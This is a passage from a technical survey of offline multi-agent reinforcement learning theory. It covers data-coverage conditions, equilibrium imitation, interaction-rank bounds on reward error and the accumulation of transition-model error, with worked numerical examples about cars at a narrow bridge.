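Cui and Du distinguish three conditions on the data. Single-policy coverage means the data cover an equilibrium. Unilateral coverage means they also cover every deviation from that equilibrium by a single agent. Uniform coverage means they cover every combination of state and joint action. With ten cars, five actions each, one step and an equilibrium without randomization, single-policy coverage requires one joint action, unilateral coverage requires 41, and uniform coverage requires nearly ten million.

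Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached a similar condition at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, for games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For each way one player could deviate from an equilibrium, they measure how uncertain the designer remains, given the data, about the features that play would then visit.

Unilateral coverage is sufficient for two-player zero-sum games. With it, Cui and Du's refined algorithm reaches a total gap of order √(C⋆SABH³/M), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A and B are the two players' numbers of actions, and C⋆ is the largest ratio of a state and joint action's probability under any one-sided deviation to its probability in the data. Apart from the factor AB, this matches the best possible rate for a single agent.

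Its necessity applies to whole classes of games. If a coverage assumption allows the data to miss even one deviation, then for every algorithm there is some game that satisfies the assumption and on which that algorithm fails. A particular game may still be solvable with less coverage. For instance, if rewards cannot exceed 1 and an agent already earns 1 at every step, that agent cannot gain from any untested deviation. Cui and Du note in a footnote that a different assumption, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, could also be minimal.

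Uniform coverage is more demanding than unilateral coverage but can give more robust results. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies preference data in which an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the samples. Its bound on the gap grows almost in proportion to ε under uniform coverage, but in proportion to √ε under unilateral coverage.

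Zhan and colleagues assume that the recorded actions are independent across agents, which rules out the pattern in Cui and Du's example. If a₂ and b₁ each appear in independent data, the pair (a₂, b₁) eventually appears too. Unilateral coverage then implies uniform coverage, because each agent's deviations include all of its actions.

Important combinations may still be extremely rare. If ten cars each choose uniformly among five actions, each of the 41 important joint actions has a probability of about one in ten million. The unilateral coefficient is then nearly ten million, even though each car's concentrability coefficient is only 5. Zhan and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of these single-agent coefficients, whose product for states and actions never exceeds the unilateral one.

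### Imitating equilibrium play

Skilled, well-adapted agents rarely make the moves that a designer needs to know about, so their logs may not be the best data to learn from. Imitation learning is an extreme case, because the learner sees the experts' states and actions but no rewards. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Learning Equilibria from Data* for two-player zero-sum games in which the experts play a Nash equilibrium. The simplest method, behavior cloning, copies how often the experts take each action in each state.

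Their upper bound on the gap of the cloned policies is a deviation coefficient times a term that shrinks as 1/√M. The coefficient is the sum of two ratios, one for each player. For each ratio, one player's optimal response to the other's cloned policy is paired with the other's original expert policy. The ratio is the largest value, over all states, of a state's probability under this pair divided by its probability in the experts' data.

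The paper also proves a lower bound. For any algorithm that cannot ask the experts further questions, there is a game in which the corresponding coefficient for the experts' own policies is infinite and the gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound equals the total discounted reward of an agent that earns 1 at every step. The result holds even with unlimited data and known transitions. A single imitator avoids this problem because no other agent is trying to lead it into unfamiliar states.

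Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) showed later the same year, in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, that a finite coefficient at the equilibrium is not enough either. Their proof uses a game with three states, which is simplified here. Player 2 chooses between a quiet state, where all rewards are 0, and a contested state, where player 1's action alone decides the reward. One of player 1's actions gives it a reward of 0.2 and the other gives it −1, and player 2 receives the negative of player 1's reward. An expert player 1 would choose the action that gives 0.2, so an expert player 2 chooses the quiet state, and the data never include the contested one.

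The imitator therefore cannot determine which action is good. If it picks each with probability one half, as behavior cloning does in unseen states, it loses 0.4 on average, and player 2 gains 0.4 by entering the contested state. Any other choice does worse in the version of the game where the two actions swap roles. Entering the contested state would be a mistake against the expert, so a coefficient based only on best responses to the experts is finite here.

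The relevant coefficient, C_max, covers best responses to every possible policy. When it is infinite, Freihaut and colleagues prove that the gap can be at least (H − 1)/60 whatever the algorithm. When it is finite, some games require on the order of C_max/ε² samples to reach a gap of ε. Behavior cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε² samples, multiplied by factors for the size of the game, so its dependence on ε is the best possible.

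These lower bounds assume that an unseen state has nothing in common with the states in the data. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut et al., 2026) drops this assumption for games that are linear in known features. It replaces C_max with a coefficient that compares features instead of states and can be much smaller. In the paper's extreme example, every state has the same features, so the coefficient is 1 even if C_max is infinite. But such features can describe hardly any real game.

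The same trade-off applies to learned rewards. In Cui and Du's example, suppose every candidate reward is the sum of one number for the row action and one for the column action. The three recorded payoffs then determine the missing one, which must be 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5. This removes the coverage problem, but neither game has this payoff, so the class is misspecified for both. A more restrictive class lets the same data determine more payoffs, but those payoffs are reliable only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

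### Deviations outside the data

Instead of assuming that the data cover every deviation well, Zhan and colleagues split the deviations into two groups. For a number C, the covered class Πᵢ(C) contains agent i's policies whose average chi-squared divergence from its behavior policy is at most C at every step. The average is over contexts and the local states that the deviation reaches. The off-support loss is what the agent forgoes if it may choose only from this class:

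suboptᵢ(C) = max over all μᵢ of Vᵢ(μᵢ × π̂₋ᵢ) − max over μᵢ in Πᵢ(C) of Vᵢ(μᵢ × π̂₋ᵢ).

The gap is exactly the most that agent i can gain from a covered deviation plus the off-support loss. Zhan and colleagues bound the first part by a multiple of C, which gives

Gapᵢ(π̂) ≤ min over C ≥ 1 of [ b·C + suboptᵢ(C) ],

where b combines the estimation and training errors and shrinks with more data and suitably chosen training parameters. Raising C admits more deviations, so the off-support loss falls while b·C rises. The inequality holds for every C at once, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, and DR-AC runs without knowing it.

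Suppose the other car at the bridge always waits, so going earns 1 and waiting earns 0. If a car went with probability q in the data, then under the covered class it can go with probability at most q + √(C·q(1 − q)), capped at 1. The off-support loss is 1 minus this maximum. The table gives the bound on the gap, with the best C in brackets.

| b | Went 20% of the time | Went 1% of the time | Never went |
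|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 (C = 4) | 0.99 (C = 1) | 1.10 (C = 1) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 (C = 4) | 0.74 (C ≈ 25) | 1.01 (C = 1) |
| 0.001 | 0.004 (C = 4) | 0.10 (C = 99) | 1.001 (C = 1) |

When the car went 20% of the time, including every deviation is best, and the bound shrinks in proportion to b. When it went only 1% of the time, the best choice at b = 0.01 is a compromise that leaves out the policy of always going. In that case, the bound becomes useful only once b is small enough to offset C = 99.

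If the car never went in the data, every policy that sometimes goes has an infinite divergence, so the off-support loss stays at 1 for every C. More data from the same behavior policy can't reduce this loss, because the covered class depends on that policy and not on the number of samples. More recordings of the car waiting would improve the estimate of the reward for waiting but provide no information about the reward for going.

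The designer cannot calculate the off-support loss, since it depends on the true rewards of actions that nobody tried. But the designer can use the logs to find which actions each agent rarely or never took in each situation. The designer then needs either new data from a policy that sometimes takes those actions or a justified assumption that links their rewards to recorded ones. Without either, the only safe upper bound on the loss is the largest possible return, H.

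## Limiting how reward error grows with the number of agents

The factors that multiply across agents apply when the reward can depend arbitrarily on all the agents. Many rewards are simpler. For example, a car's reward may depend on its own progress and on how close it comes to each of its neighbors, with the effects of the neighbors adding up. Zhan and colleagues describe this structure with a single number, the interaction rank, and prove that the error grows exponentially only in that number.

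### Interaction rank

For agent i, let x stand for the context together with agent i's own state and action, and let yⱼ stand for the state and action of another agent j. There are W = N − 1 other agents. A reward has interaction rank K if it is a sum of parts that each involve agent i and at most K − 1 others:

rᵢ(x, y₁, …, y_W) = g(x) + Σⱼ gⱼ(x, yⱼ) + Σⱼ,ₗ gⱼₗ(x, yⱼ, yₗ) + …

The second sum runs over pairs of other agents, and the series stops at groups of K − 1 other agents. When K = N, the series can represent any reward.

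If a car's reward measures only its own progress, K = 1. If the reward also subtracts a penalty for each car that comes too close, K = 2. Games with K = 2 include polymatrix games, which *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) defines as games where each player's reward is a sum of pairwise rewards, one for each opponent. A small change in the reward can raise the rank a lot. If the reward instead subtracts a single fixed penalty whenever at least one other car is too close, the effect of each car depends on where all the others are, and K = N.

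In a network game, an agent's reward depends only on its neighbors. Zhan and colleagues give K as d, the number of neighbors, but their definition also counts agent i, so K = d + 1 when the reward depends jointly on all d neighbors. If the neighbors' effects are additive, K = 2 for any number of neighbors.

Low rank also makes a reward easier to store and learn. A table for a network game needs Aᵈ⁺¹ entries per agent instead of Aᴺ, where A is the number of actions (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). With ten cars, five actions and two neighbors each, that is 125 entries instead of nearly ten million. A smaller table allows fewer candidate reward functions, which reduces the error on the data. If each entry can take 100 values, the logarithm of the number of candidates is about 45 million for the full table but about 1,000 for a pairwise reward, which needs nine tables of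 25 entries.

Smooth rewards have approximately low rank near any fixed joint action. A first-order Taylor expansion in the other agents' actions has rank 2, and each further order adds at most one. But the approximation is accurate only while the other agents stay near that joint action, and trained policies may move away from it.

### Making the parts comparable

An error in a pairwise part depends on only two agents. If no action by either agent is more than C times as likely under the new policies as in the data, the squared error of that part grows by a factor of at most C², even in a game with ten agents. To use this result, the designer needs a bound on the error of each part, but least squares bounds only the error of their sum.

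The two can differ because the parts are not unique. Suppose the learned part for car 2 is 0.3 too high everywhere and the part for car 3 is 0.3 too low everywhere. These errors cancel, so the learned reward is exactly right even though both parts are wrong.

Zhan and colleagues remove this freedom by standardizing both rewards. They rewrite the parts so that each has mean zero under the data in every other agent it involves, with x and the remaining agents held fixed. For a pairwise part the new version is

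g′ⱼ(x, yⱼ) = gⱼ(x, yⱼ) − E[ gⱼ(x, yⱼ) | x ],

and the subtracted mean moves into g(x). For a part with two other agents it is

g′ⱼₗ = gⱼₗ − Eⱼ[gⱼₗ] − Eₗ[gⱼₗ] + Eⱼₗ[gⱼₗ],

where the subscript on E shows whose recorded behavior the average runs over. Every correction term involves fewer agents than the original part, so a lower-order part can absorb it. Working down from the largest groups to g(x) standardizes the whole reward without raising its rank.

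In the narrow bridge example, the learned reward was too high by 0.8 when both cars went, and car 2 went 20% of the time in the data. The average error when car 1 goes is therefore 0.16, which is assigned to g(x). The remaining error is in the pairwise part, and it is 0.64 if car 2 also goes and −0.16 if car 2 waits. Neither part has any error when car 1 waits.

### The robustness theorem

Let e be the learned reward minus the true one, and let ε be its mean squared value on the data. For a group S of k other agents, let Δ_S be the part of e that involves exactly the agents in S, after standardization. Zhan and colleagues prove that the mean square of Δ_S is at most 2ᵏε, assuming that both rewards have rank K and that the recorded agents behave independently given x.

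1. Average e over the recorded behavior of every agent outside S. Averaging cannot raise a mean square, so the result, e_S, still has a mean square of at most ε. Any part that involves an agent outside S averages to zero. What remains in e_S is the sum of the parts whose agents all belong to S.
2. For each agent in S, draw a second, independent copy of its state and action from the data distribution. Evaluate e_S at all 2ᵏ combinations of originals and copies, and add the results, with a minus sign wherever the number of copies is odd. If a part leaves out some agent in S, swapping that agent's original for its copy flips the sign but not the value, so the part cancels. Only the alternating sum of Δ_S survives.
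3. The square of a sum of 2ᵏ terms is at most 2ᵏ times the sum of their squares. The alternating sum therefore has a mean square of at most 2ᵏ · 2ᵏ · ε = 4ᵏε.
4. Now compute the same mean square from Δ_S. Any two of its terms use independent draws for at least one agent, and Δ_S has mean zero in that agent, so their product averages to zero. The 2ᵏ squared terms remain, each with mean E[Δ_S²]. Hence 2ᵏ E[Δ_S²] ≤ 4ᵏε, and dividing by 2ᵏ gives the result.

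With a single other agent, step 2 is the difference e_S(x, y) − e_S(x, y′), which cancels g(x). The mean square of this difference is at most 4ε and equals 2E[Δ_S²], so E[Δ_S²] ≤ 2ε.

The rest of the proof shifts each part separately to the new policies. Suppose they make no value of x, and no state and action of any other agent, more than C times as likely as in the data. A part with k other agents then has a squared error of at most Cᵏ⁺¹ · 2ᵏ · ε. There are on the order of Wᴷ⁻¹ parts, and the square of their sum is at most the number of parts times the sum of their squares. Up to a constant, this gives

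E_new[ (r⋆ᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² ] ≤ (2W)²⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ · Cᴷ · ε.

Without the rank assumption, the factor is Cᵂ⁺¹. DR-AC's analysis handles both reward errors the same way, except that it bounds the shift of each part with the chi-squared lemma instead of the largest ratio. Zhan and colleagues also apply the theorem to an existing offline algorithm whose guarantee depends on how much the squared reward error can grow when one agent deviates from an equilibrium. With low-rank rewards, that growth is exponential in K rather than N.

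### How large the factor is

With ten agents, pairwise rewards and C = 5, the theorem's factor is 18² × 5² = 8,100, compared with 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, for an unrestricted reward. With C = 2, the theorem's factor is no improvement, at 1,296 compared with 1,024 for an unrestricted reward.

That is a weakness of the bound, not of low-rank rewards. The proof allows every part an error of up to 2ᵏε, but the parts cannot all be that wrong at once. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends a 1948 result by Hoeffding, which implies that the standardized parts are uncorrelated when the inputs are independent, so their mean squares add up to the total. At the bridge, g(x) contributes 0.00512 and the pairwise part 0.02048, which sum to 0.0256, the mean squared error on the data.

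If all the parts share a total of ε, the factor becomes n · Cᴷ, where n is the number of parts. For pairwise rewards, n equals the number of agents.

| Agents | C | Theorem's factor | Factor with uncorrelated parts | Unrestricted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,296 | 40 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 5 | 8,100 | 250 | 9.8 million |
| 50 | 2 | 38,416 | 200 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50 | 5 | 240,100 | 1,250 | 8.9 × 10³⁴ |

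The remaining growth with the number of agents can actually occur. Suppose that, whenever car 1 goes, the learned reward has a small error for each of the nine other cars, proportional to 0.8 if that car goes and −0.2 if it waits. In data where every car goes 20% of the time, these errors largely cancel. If all ten cars always go, the errors all have the same sign, and the squared error is 180 times its average on the data. Any valid factor for ten cars and C = 5 must therefore be at least 180.

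Independent data are essential here. Ferrere and colleagues explain that with dependent inputs, a part is guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with functions of a strict subset of its own variables, so the parts for two different cars can be correlated. If cars 2 and 3 nearly always act alike in the logs, opposite errors in their parts nearly cancel and barely affect the least-squares loss. The errors no longer cancel once the two cars act differently. Their decomposition remains unique and stable if the joint density is bounded above and away from zero, which suggests that a weaker version of the theorem would still hold under mild dependence.

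### An experiment with 50 agents

Zhan and colleagues tested the idea in a one-step game with 50 agents, each of which picks a number aᵢ between −1 and 1. Agent i's reward is

rᵢ = aᵢ · (a₁ + … + a₅₀) / √50, plus noise,

so it does best by choosing an extreme value on the same side as the others' total. This reward has rank 2. In the data, all agents chose uniformly at random.

The researchers fitted three kinds of reward model, or critic, by least squares. The single-agent critic took only agent i's own action, aᵢ, as input. The pairwise critic summed the outputs of 50 small networks, each taking aᵢ and one agent's action as input. The joint-action critic was a single network that took all 50 actions and had roughly as many parameters as the pairwise critic. The researchers then trained the policies with TD3+BC, a standard offline method that improves a policy against the critic while penalizing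 distance from the recorded actions. Over 10 trials, the pairwise critic gave by far the smallest maximum gap across agents, followed by the joint-action critic and then the single-agent critic.

The single-agent critic is the simplest to fit, but it fails. In the data, the other agents' actions average zero, so the best prediction from aᵢ alone is aᵢ²/√50, which is the same for −1 and 1. If the other 49 agents each settle on −1 or 1 at random, the sum of their actions is typically about 7 in absolute value. An agent on the wrong side could then gain about 2 by switching.

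Single-agent critics are common in online cooperative training. Value decomposition networks, for example, combine one value function per agent. Zhan and colleagues explain that online agents keep collecting new samples, so even a single-agent critic can track the expected reward as the others change their policies. In this game, agent i would learn from new data which side the others currently favor, but an offline critic continues to average over the others' logged actions.

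In a second environment, the reward was aᵢ² plus noise, which has rank 1. The single-agent and pairwise critics both did well, but the joint-action critic's maximum gap stayed close to 1, the largest possible value in that game. The maximum gap is a strict measure, since one badly trained agent out of 50 is enough to make it large.

These results support choosing a critic whose structure matches the reward, but they do not test the theorem's factor. The game always has the same number of agents. It also has only one step and no transitions, so it cannot show how reward errors interact with errors in the dynamics or with shifts in the states that agents visit. The gap is measured for deterministic policies, which put all their probability on a single point of a continuous range, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound.

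### Choosing the rank

Zhan and colleagues recommend the smallest rank K that can still represent the true reward. Choosing K too high weakens the guarantee and increases the data it requires. With ten agents and C = 5, raising K from 2 to 3 increases the theorem's factor from 8,100 to about 13 million, which is worse than assuming no structure. With uncorrelated parts, the factor rises from 250 to 5,750.

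A higher rank can also require much more computation. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) describes a dilemma for coordination graphs, which split a team's value into parts for small groups of agents. Pairwise graphs are manageable but cannot represent every task, while larger groups quickly require too much computation. This matters less for DR-AC, which never searches for the best joint action.

If K is too low, the model leaves out real interactions, and more data will not recover them. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a target whose state depends on simultaneous attacks by three agents, a dependence that no sum of pairwise terms can represent.

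The omission can be hard to detect in the data. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, consider a reward model that omits an interaction worth c between two agents. The interaction occurs when both take an action that each takes with probability p in the log. Omitting it adds c²p² to the mean squared error on the log, but c²p if one of the agents always takes the action and c² if both do. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.05, these errors are 0.0016, 0.032 and 0.64. A designer who compares ranks by their loss on held-out data could easily dismiss the interaction as noise.

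If p = 0 for the deviating agent, no method can find the interaction, for the same reason that no algorithm could tell Cui and Du's two games apart. Wang and colleagues show that a rank-1 game and a rank-2 game can have identical logs.

Where the log does cover the relevant actions, Wang and colleagues choose K by testing each model on the behavior it would lead to. Their method, Selective Interaction-Rank Validation (SIRV), works for one-step games with finitely many actions and known logging probabilities:

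1. Fit a reward model for each candidate K on half the data and compute a CCE of each learned game. Mix each equilibrium with the logged behavior.
2. List these mixtures along with every version in which one agent switches to a fixed action.
3. Use the other half of the data, reweighted, to compute a confidence interval for every model's error on every distribution in the list.
4. Return the smallest K whose worst-case upper bound is within a set tolerance of the best. Return nothing if the log doesn't support the list or the intervals are too wide.

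The intervals also bound the true gap from above by the gap in the learned game plus the square roots of two error bounds, one for the mixture and one for the deviations. This is the three-term split with a computable bound in place of each unknown reward error.

The tests compared SIRV with a baseline that chose K by held-out loss on the log. When SIRV returned nothing, it used the baseline's choice. Each method was scored by how far its chosen model's gap exceeded the smallest gap among the candidates. On 512 congestion games, in which players share resources that slow down with use, this excess averaged 0.0154 for the baseline and 0.0022 for SIRV. In 2,048 games of rank 3, where the noise varied and only K = 1 and K = 2 were available, SIRV was better than the baseline on average but worse in about a quarter of the games. Simple reweighted error estimates without confidence intervals did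 slightly better than SIRV on average in both tests, but they provide no guarantee.

The check becomes harder as the number of agents grows. SIRV returned an answer in 98% of cases with three players but only 46% with eight, and the share of cases with a guaranteed gap of 0.30 or less fell from 90% to 15%. SIRV estimates the error for each joint action separately, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Assuming low rank would avoid this, but SIRV is meant to check that assumption.

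### Limiting how many agents change at once

Jin and Montana's *Partial Action Replacement* (2026) also limits distribution shift, but without restricting the reward. It trains a shared Q-function for a cooperative team. Each update evaluates the next step using new actions for only k agents and recorded actions for the rest. Like Zhan and colleagues, Jin and Montana assume that the agents in the data acted independently.

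They prove that the resulting shift in the states and actions visited grows at most linearly with k. This contrasts with the exponential factors above partly because they measure the shift in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For independent agents, total variation grows at most linearly even if everyone changes policy. But a small total variation limits the effect of a reward error only if the error is bounded everywhere, not just small on the data.

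Updates with small k, however, provide little information about coordinated changes. In a cooperative navigation task with random data, replacing one agent's action at a time scored 77.7, against 62.2 for an existing method that Jin and Montana describe as using full joint-action updates. With expert data, where the agents' actions were highly coordinated, it scored 97.2 against 112. Their main algorithm therefore mixes updates with different k and gives less weight to those on which an ensemble of Q-functions disagrees. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026), a follow-up, presents a method that learns how many actions to replace in each state. Its error bound grows with the expected number of replacements.

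## Bounding the error of the transition model

With decoupled transitions, the designer can fit a separate transition model for each car. The errors of the N models add up instead of multiplying, and the bound requires no counterpart to interaction rank. The number of steps matters more than it did for rewards, because a model that misplaces a car at one step usually misplaces it at later steps too.

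### The error on the data

For each agent and step, DR-AC uses maximum likelihood. From a set 𝒫 of candidate models, it picks the one under which the recorded next states were most probable. The L1 distance measures how far the chosen model is from the truth:

‖P̂ᵢ − P⋆ᵢ‖₁ = Σₛ′ | P̂ᵢ(s′ | c, sᵢ, aᵢ) − P⋆ᵢ(s′ | c, sᵢ, aᵢ) |.

The L1 distance between the true and modeled next-state distributions ranges from 0 to 2, because probability the model assigns to the wrong state counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. Suppose a car stays in its lane with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes lanes. If the model estimates 0.8 for staying and 0.2 for changing, each estimate is off by 0.1 and the distance is 0.2.

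Zhan and colleagues use a known guarantee for this method. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the fits satisfy

E[ ‖P̂ᵢ,ₕ − P⋆ᵢ,ₕ‖₁² ] ≤ ε_P, where ε_P is of order log(HN|𝒫|/δ) / M.

The expectation is again over the data distribution. With the numbers from the reward example, the logarithm is still about 22 and the typical L1 error is about 0.047, so the model puts about 2.3% of the probability in the wrong place.

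The standard proof uses the product of √(P/P⋆) over all M samples, where P is a candidate model and P⋆ is the true one. This product exceeds 1 if P fits the data better than P⋆. Its expected value is (1 − D²/2)ᴹ, where D² is the average of Σₛ′ (√P − √P⋆)² over the data distribution. By Markov's inequality, P therefore fits better than P⋆ with probability at most exp(−MD²/2). A union bound over 𝒫 then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits better than P⋆ has D² ≤ 2 log(|𝒫|/δ)/M. The average squared L1 distance between P and P⋆ is at most 4D².

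As with rewards, the guarantee requires the set of candidates to contain the true model. It also measures error in L1 distance, which doesn't account for how close two states are. If a car's movement is deterministic and the model places the car one centimeter from its true position, the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible value, even though the reward may barely change.

### How errors accumulate over steps

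Let dₕ be the distribution of one agent's state and action at step h under some policy and the true dynamics, and d̂ₕ the distribution under the same policy and the learned dynamics. Zhan and colleagues prove that, averaged over contexts,

‖dₕ − d̂ₕ‖₁ ≤ Σ E[ ‖P̂ₕ′ − P⋆ₕ′‖₁ ], summed over the earlier steps h′ = 1, …, h − 1,

where each expectation is over the states and actions that the policy reaches under the true dynamics.

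The proof applies the learned model for one step to the true distribution at step h − 1. The result differs from dₕ by at most the average one-step error at h − 1. It differs from d̂ₕ by at most the distance between the true and learned distributions at h − 1, because applying the same model to both cannot increase the distance between them. The policy is the same in both cases, so the choice of actions adds no error. The two distributions agree at the first step, so the distance between dₕ and d̂ₕ is at most the sum of the average one-step errors before step h.

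For example, suppose a car starts in the left lane. At each step, it stays in the left lane with probability 0.9 if it is already there, and moves back from the right lane with probability 0.2. The learned model uses 0.8 instead of 0.9 but is correct for the right lane.

| Step | True probability of left lane | Learned probability | L1 distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
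| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 |

The distance at step 3 is smaller than the bound because the car can return to the left lane, which partly corrects the earlier error.

If the car earns 1 for each step in the left lane, its true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.83 = 2.73 and its value in the learned model is 2.48, so the transition error is 0.25. Zhan and colleagues bound the transition error by the sum of the L1 distances over all steps, which is 0.50 here, or 0.58 using the bounds on those distances. Half the sum would be enough because rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their analysis ignores constant factors.

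If every one-step error is at most e, the sum over an episode of H steps is at most e·H(H − 1)/2. With H = 20 and e = 0.047, this bound is about 8.9, even if the policy reaches the same states and actions as the data. The largest possible return is 20.

### From one agent to all of them

An agent's reward can depend on every agent's state, so the transition terms involve the joint distribution. With decoupled transitions and product policies, the agents' states and actions are independent given the context. Zhan and colleagues show that the L1 distance between the true and learned joint distributions is then at most the sum of the distances for the individual agents. They replace the true distributions with the learned ones, one agent at a time. Each replacement changes a single factor of the product, and the other factors sum to 1.

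If two cars both follow the lane example, the joint distance at step 3 is about 0.45, and the bound is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. For ten cars the bound is 3, which is uninformative because no L1 distance exceeds 2. Still, the bound grows linearly in N. Each model also has to transfer to new behavior by only one car, so the factors for distribution shift do not multiply across agents.

Independence requires more than separate physical dynamics. In *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derive the product form from both decoupled transitions and policies that use only local states. They call the restriction on policies a major limitation, since real agents may also respond to their neighbors. If car 2 brakes whenever it sees car 1 ahead, the two positions become correlated even though neither car physically moves the other.

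Shared randomness can also break independence. *Scalable and Independent Learning of Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games* (Qin and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of households that store solar energy. A household's stored energy depends on its own consumption and the sunlight it receives, so the transitions are roughly independent if the households are far apart. Neighbors' transitions are not independent, because they share the same weather. In DR-AC's setting, the public context could include weather that stays fixed for the whole episode, but not weather that changes from step to step.

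### When one agent moves another's state

Suppose two cars that enter the narrow bridge together get stuck, so that neither crosses. In the data each car goes 20% of the time, so a car that goes will cross 80% of the time. A decoupled model learns a crossing probability of 0.8, which matches the car's own records exactly, and more data will not change it. But if both cars learn to go every time, the true crossing probability is 0, and the L1 error for each car is 1.6.

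The designer can check whether the cars' transitions are decoupled by refitting each car's model with the other cars' states and actions as extra inputs. If this improves the likelihood on held-out data, the transitions are coupled. The check can still miss an interaction that rarely occurs in the data.

A joint transition model could represent the interaction, but its size would again grow exponentially with the number of agents. For ten cars with 100 local states and five actions each, a joint transition table needs about 10²⁷ rows, compared with 500 for each car's separate table. The factors for distribution shift would also multiply across agents, as they do for unrestricted rewards.

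Coupling also prevents the reduction to a single-agent problem that the online-learning term relies on. Zhan and colleagues leave more general Markov games to future work.

### Why state coverage needs its own assumption

The likelihood guarantee applies to the recorded states and actions, whereas the accumulated error depends on those a policy reaches. The chi-squared lemma handles the change in actions. For states, Zhan and colleagues rely on C_S, the assumed limit on how much likelier any policy can make a local state than it is in the data. If the chi-squared divergence of the policy's actions from the behavior policy is at most C, the average one-step error is at most

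√( C_S · (1 + C) · ε_P ).

Regularizing actions cannot replace this assumption, because small changes in action probabilities compound. Suppose a car advances one position each time it goes, and the logged car went with probability 0.2 at each step. A policy that goes with probability 0.5 has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.5625 from the logged policy at each step, but after ten steps it is about 9,500 times as likely to have advanced ten positions. Even the average ratio for positions, which is 1 plus their chi-squared divergence, is about 87. C_S also has to cover the policy that always goes, whose ratio is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million.

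Better data collection can reduce C_S. Zhan and colleagues allow the recorded states to come from a distribution other than the behavior policy's. If the designer starts recordings from each of the 11 possible positions equally often at every step, C_S is at most 11. More generally, C_S is at most 1/p, where p is the lowest probability of any local state in the data across all contexts and steps. The assumption concerns one agent at a time, so C_S does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Zhang and colleagues also require the agents to explore the states sufficiently. Their sample bound for learning a Nash equilibrium grows as 1/c⁶, where c measures that exploration.

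### The bounds on the transition terms

Combining these steps gives the following bounds for a covered deviation, averaged over the T training iterations and up to constant factors.

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Transition error under the deviation | H²·√(C_S·C·ε_P) + H²N·√(C_S·(TH/λ)·ε_P) |
| Transition error under the trained policies | H²N·√(C_S·(TH/λ)·ε_P) |
| Extra mismatch in the online-learning term | H³·√(C_S·C·ε_P) |

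The factor H² comes from adding one-step errors over all earlier steps and then adding the resulting distances over the episode. C bounds the divergence of agent i's deviation, and TH/λ bounds how far regularized training can move each agent from its behavior policy. Both divergences appear in the error under the deviation because agent i deviates while the other agents follow their trained policies.

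The extra mismatch arises because the performance difference lemma averages agent i's regret over the local states that the deviation reaches in the learned game. The bound on that regret includes the deviation's divergence from the behavior policy, but the covered class limits this divergence only on average over the states reached in the true game. Zhan and colleagues therefore average the regret over those states instead. Regret in one iteration can differ by up to order H between states, so this change introduces an error of about H times the accumulated L1 distance, which adds a third factor of H. There is no factor of N because only agent i's own transition model matters.

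Defining the covered class by the learned states would remove this mismatch, but it would require the same kind of correction for the reward and transition errors under the deviation, because those errors are averages over true states.

These bounds are loose for long episodes. With H = 20, C_S = 2, C = 4 and ε_P = 0.0022, the part of the transition error that comes from agent i's own deviation has a bound of about 53, and the extra mismatch has a bound of about 1,060 (with the unspecified constants set to 1). No agent can gain more than 20 in such an episode. The bounds are this large because they assume that every model error changes the value in the same direction and by as much as possible. In practice, many errors will move probability between states of similar value, which changes the value little.

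### Measuring uncertainty state by state

C_S is a single worst-case number. Other analyses measure how well the data determine the transitions at each particular state and action. In a linear Markov game, the designer describes each state and action by a vector φ of d known features, and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The usual measure of uncertainty is

√( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data.

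Λ is a feature covariance matrix without the centering and scaling. If the data contain 10,000 samples with features (1, 0) and 100 with features (0, 1), the uncertainty is about 0.01 for (1, 0) and 0.10 for (0, 1). For a state and action with features (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.05, even though no sample has those features. Zhong and colleagues use a measure of this kind in their coverage condition for offline two-player games.

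*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games with Large State Space* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses features that describe the shared state and only agent i's own action. The transition probabilities, averaged over the other agents' actions, are linear in these features, so one agent's action may affect another's state. In a game small enough to tabulate, the feature dimension d is the number of joint states multiplied by the largest number of actions any single agent has, rather than by the number of joint actions. For ten cars with five actions each, this multiplier is five instead of nearly ten million. The number of joint states can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

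The linear weights depend on the other agents' policies, which is a problem when the dataset is fixed. At the bridge, going leads to a crossing 80% of the time against the logged behavior but never against a car that always goes, even though agent i's features are the same in both cases. Gai and Shi's algorithms can handle such changes because they collect new samples from a simulator or through online play. With a fixed dataset, the designer needs to model joint actions or assume decoupled transitions.

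### One recursion for reward and transition errors

Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, study games in which every agent receives several rewards at once, such as traffic throughput and fairness. Their error envelope combines reward and transition errors in one backward recursion:

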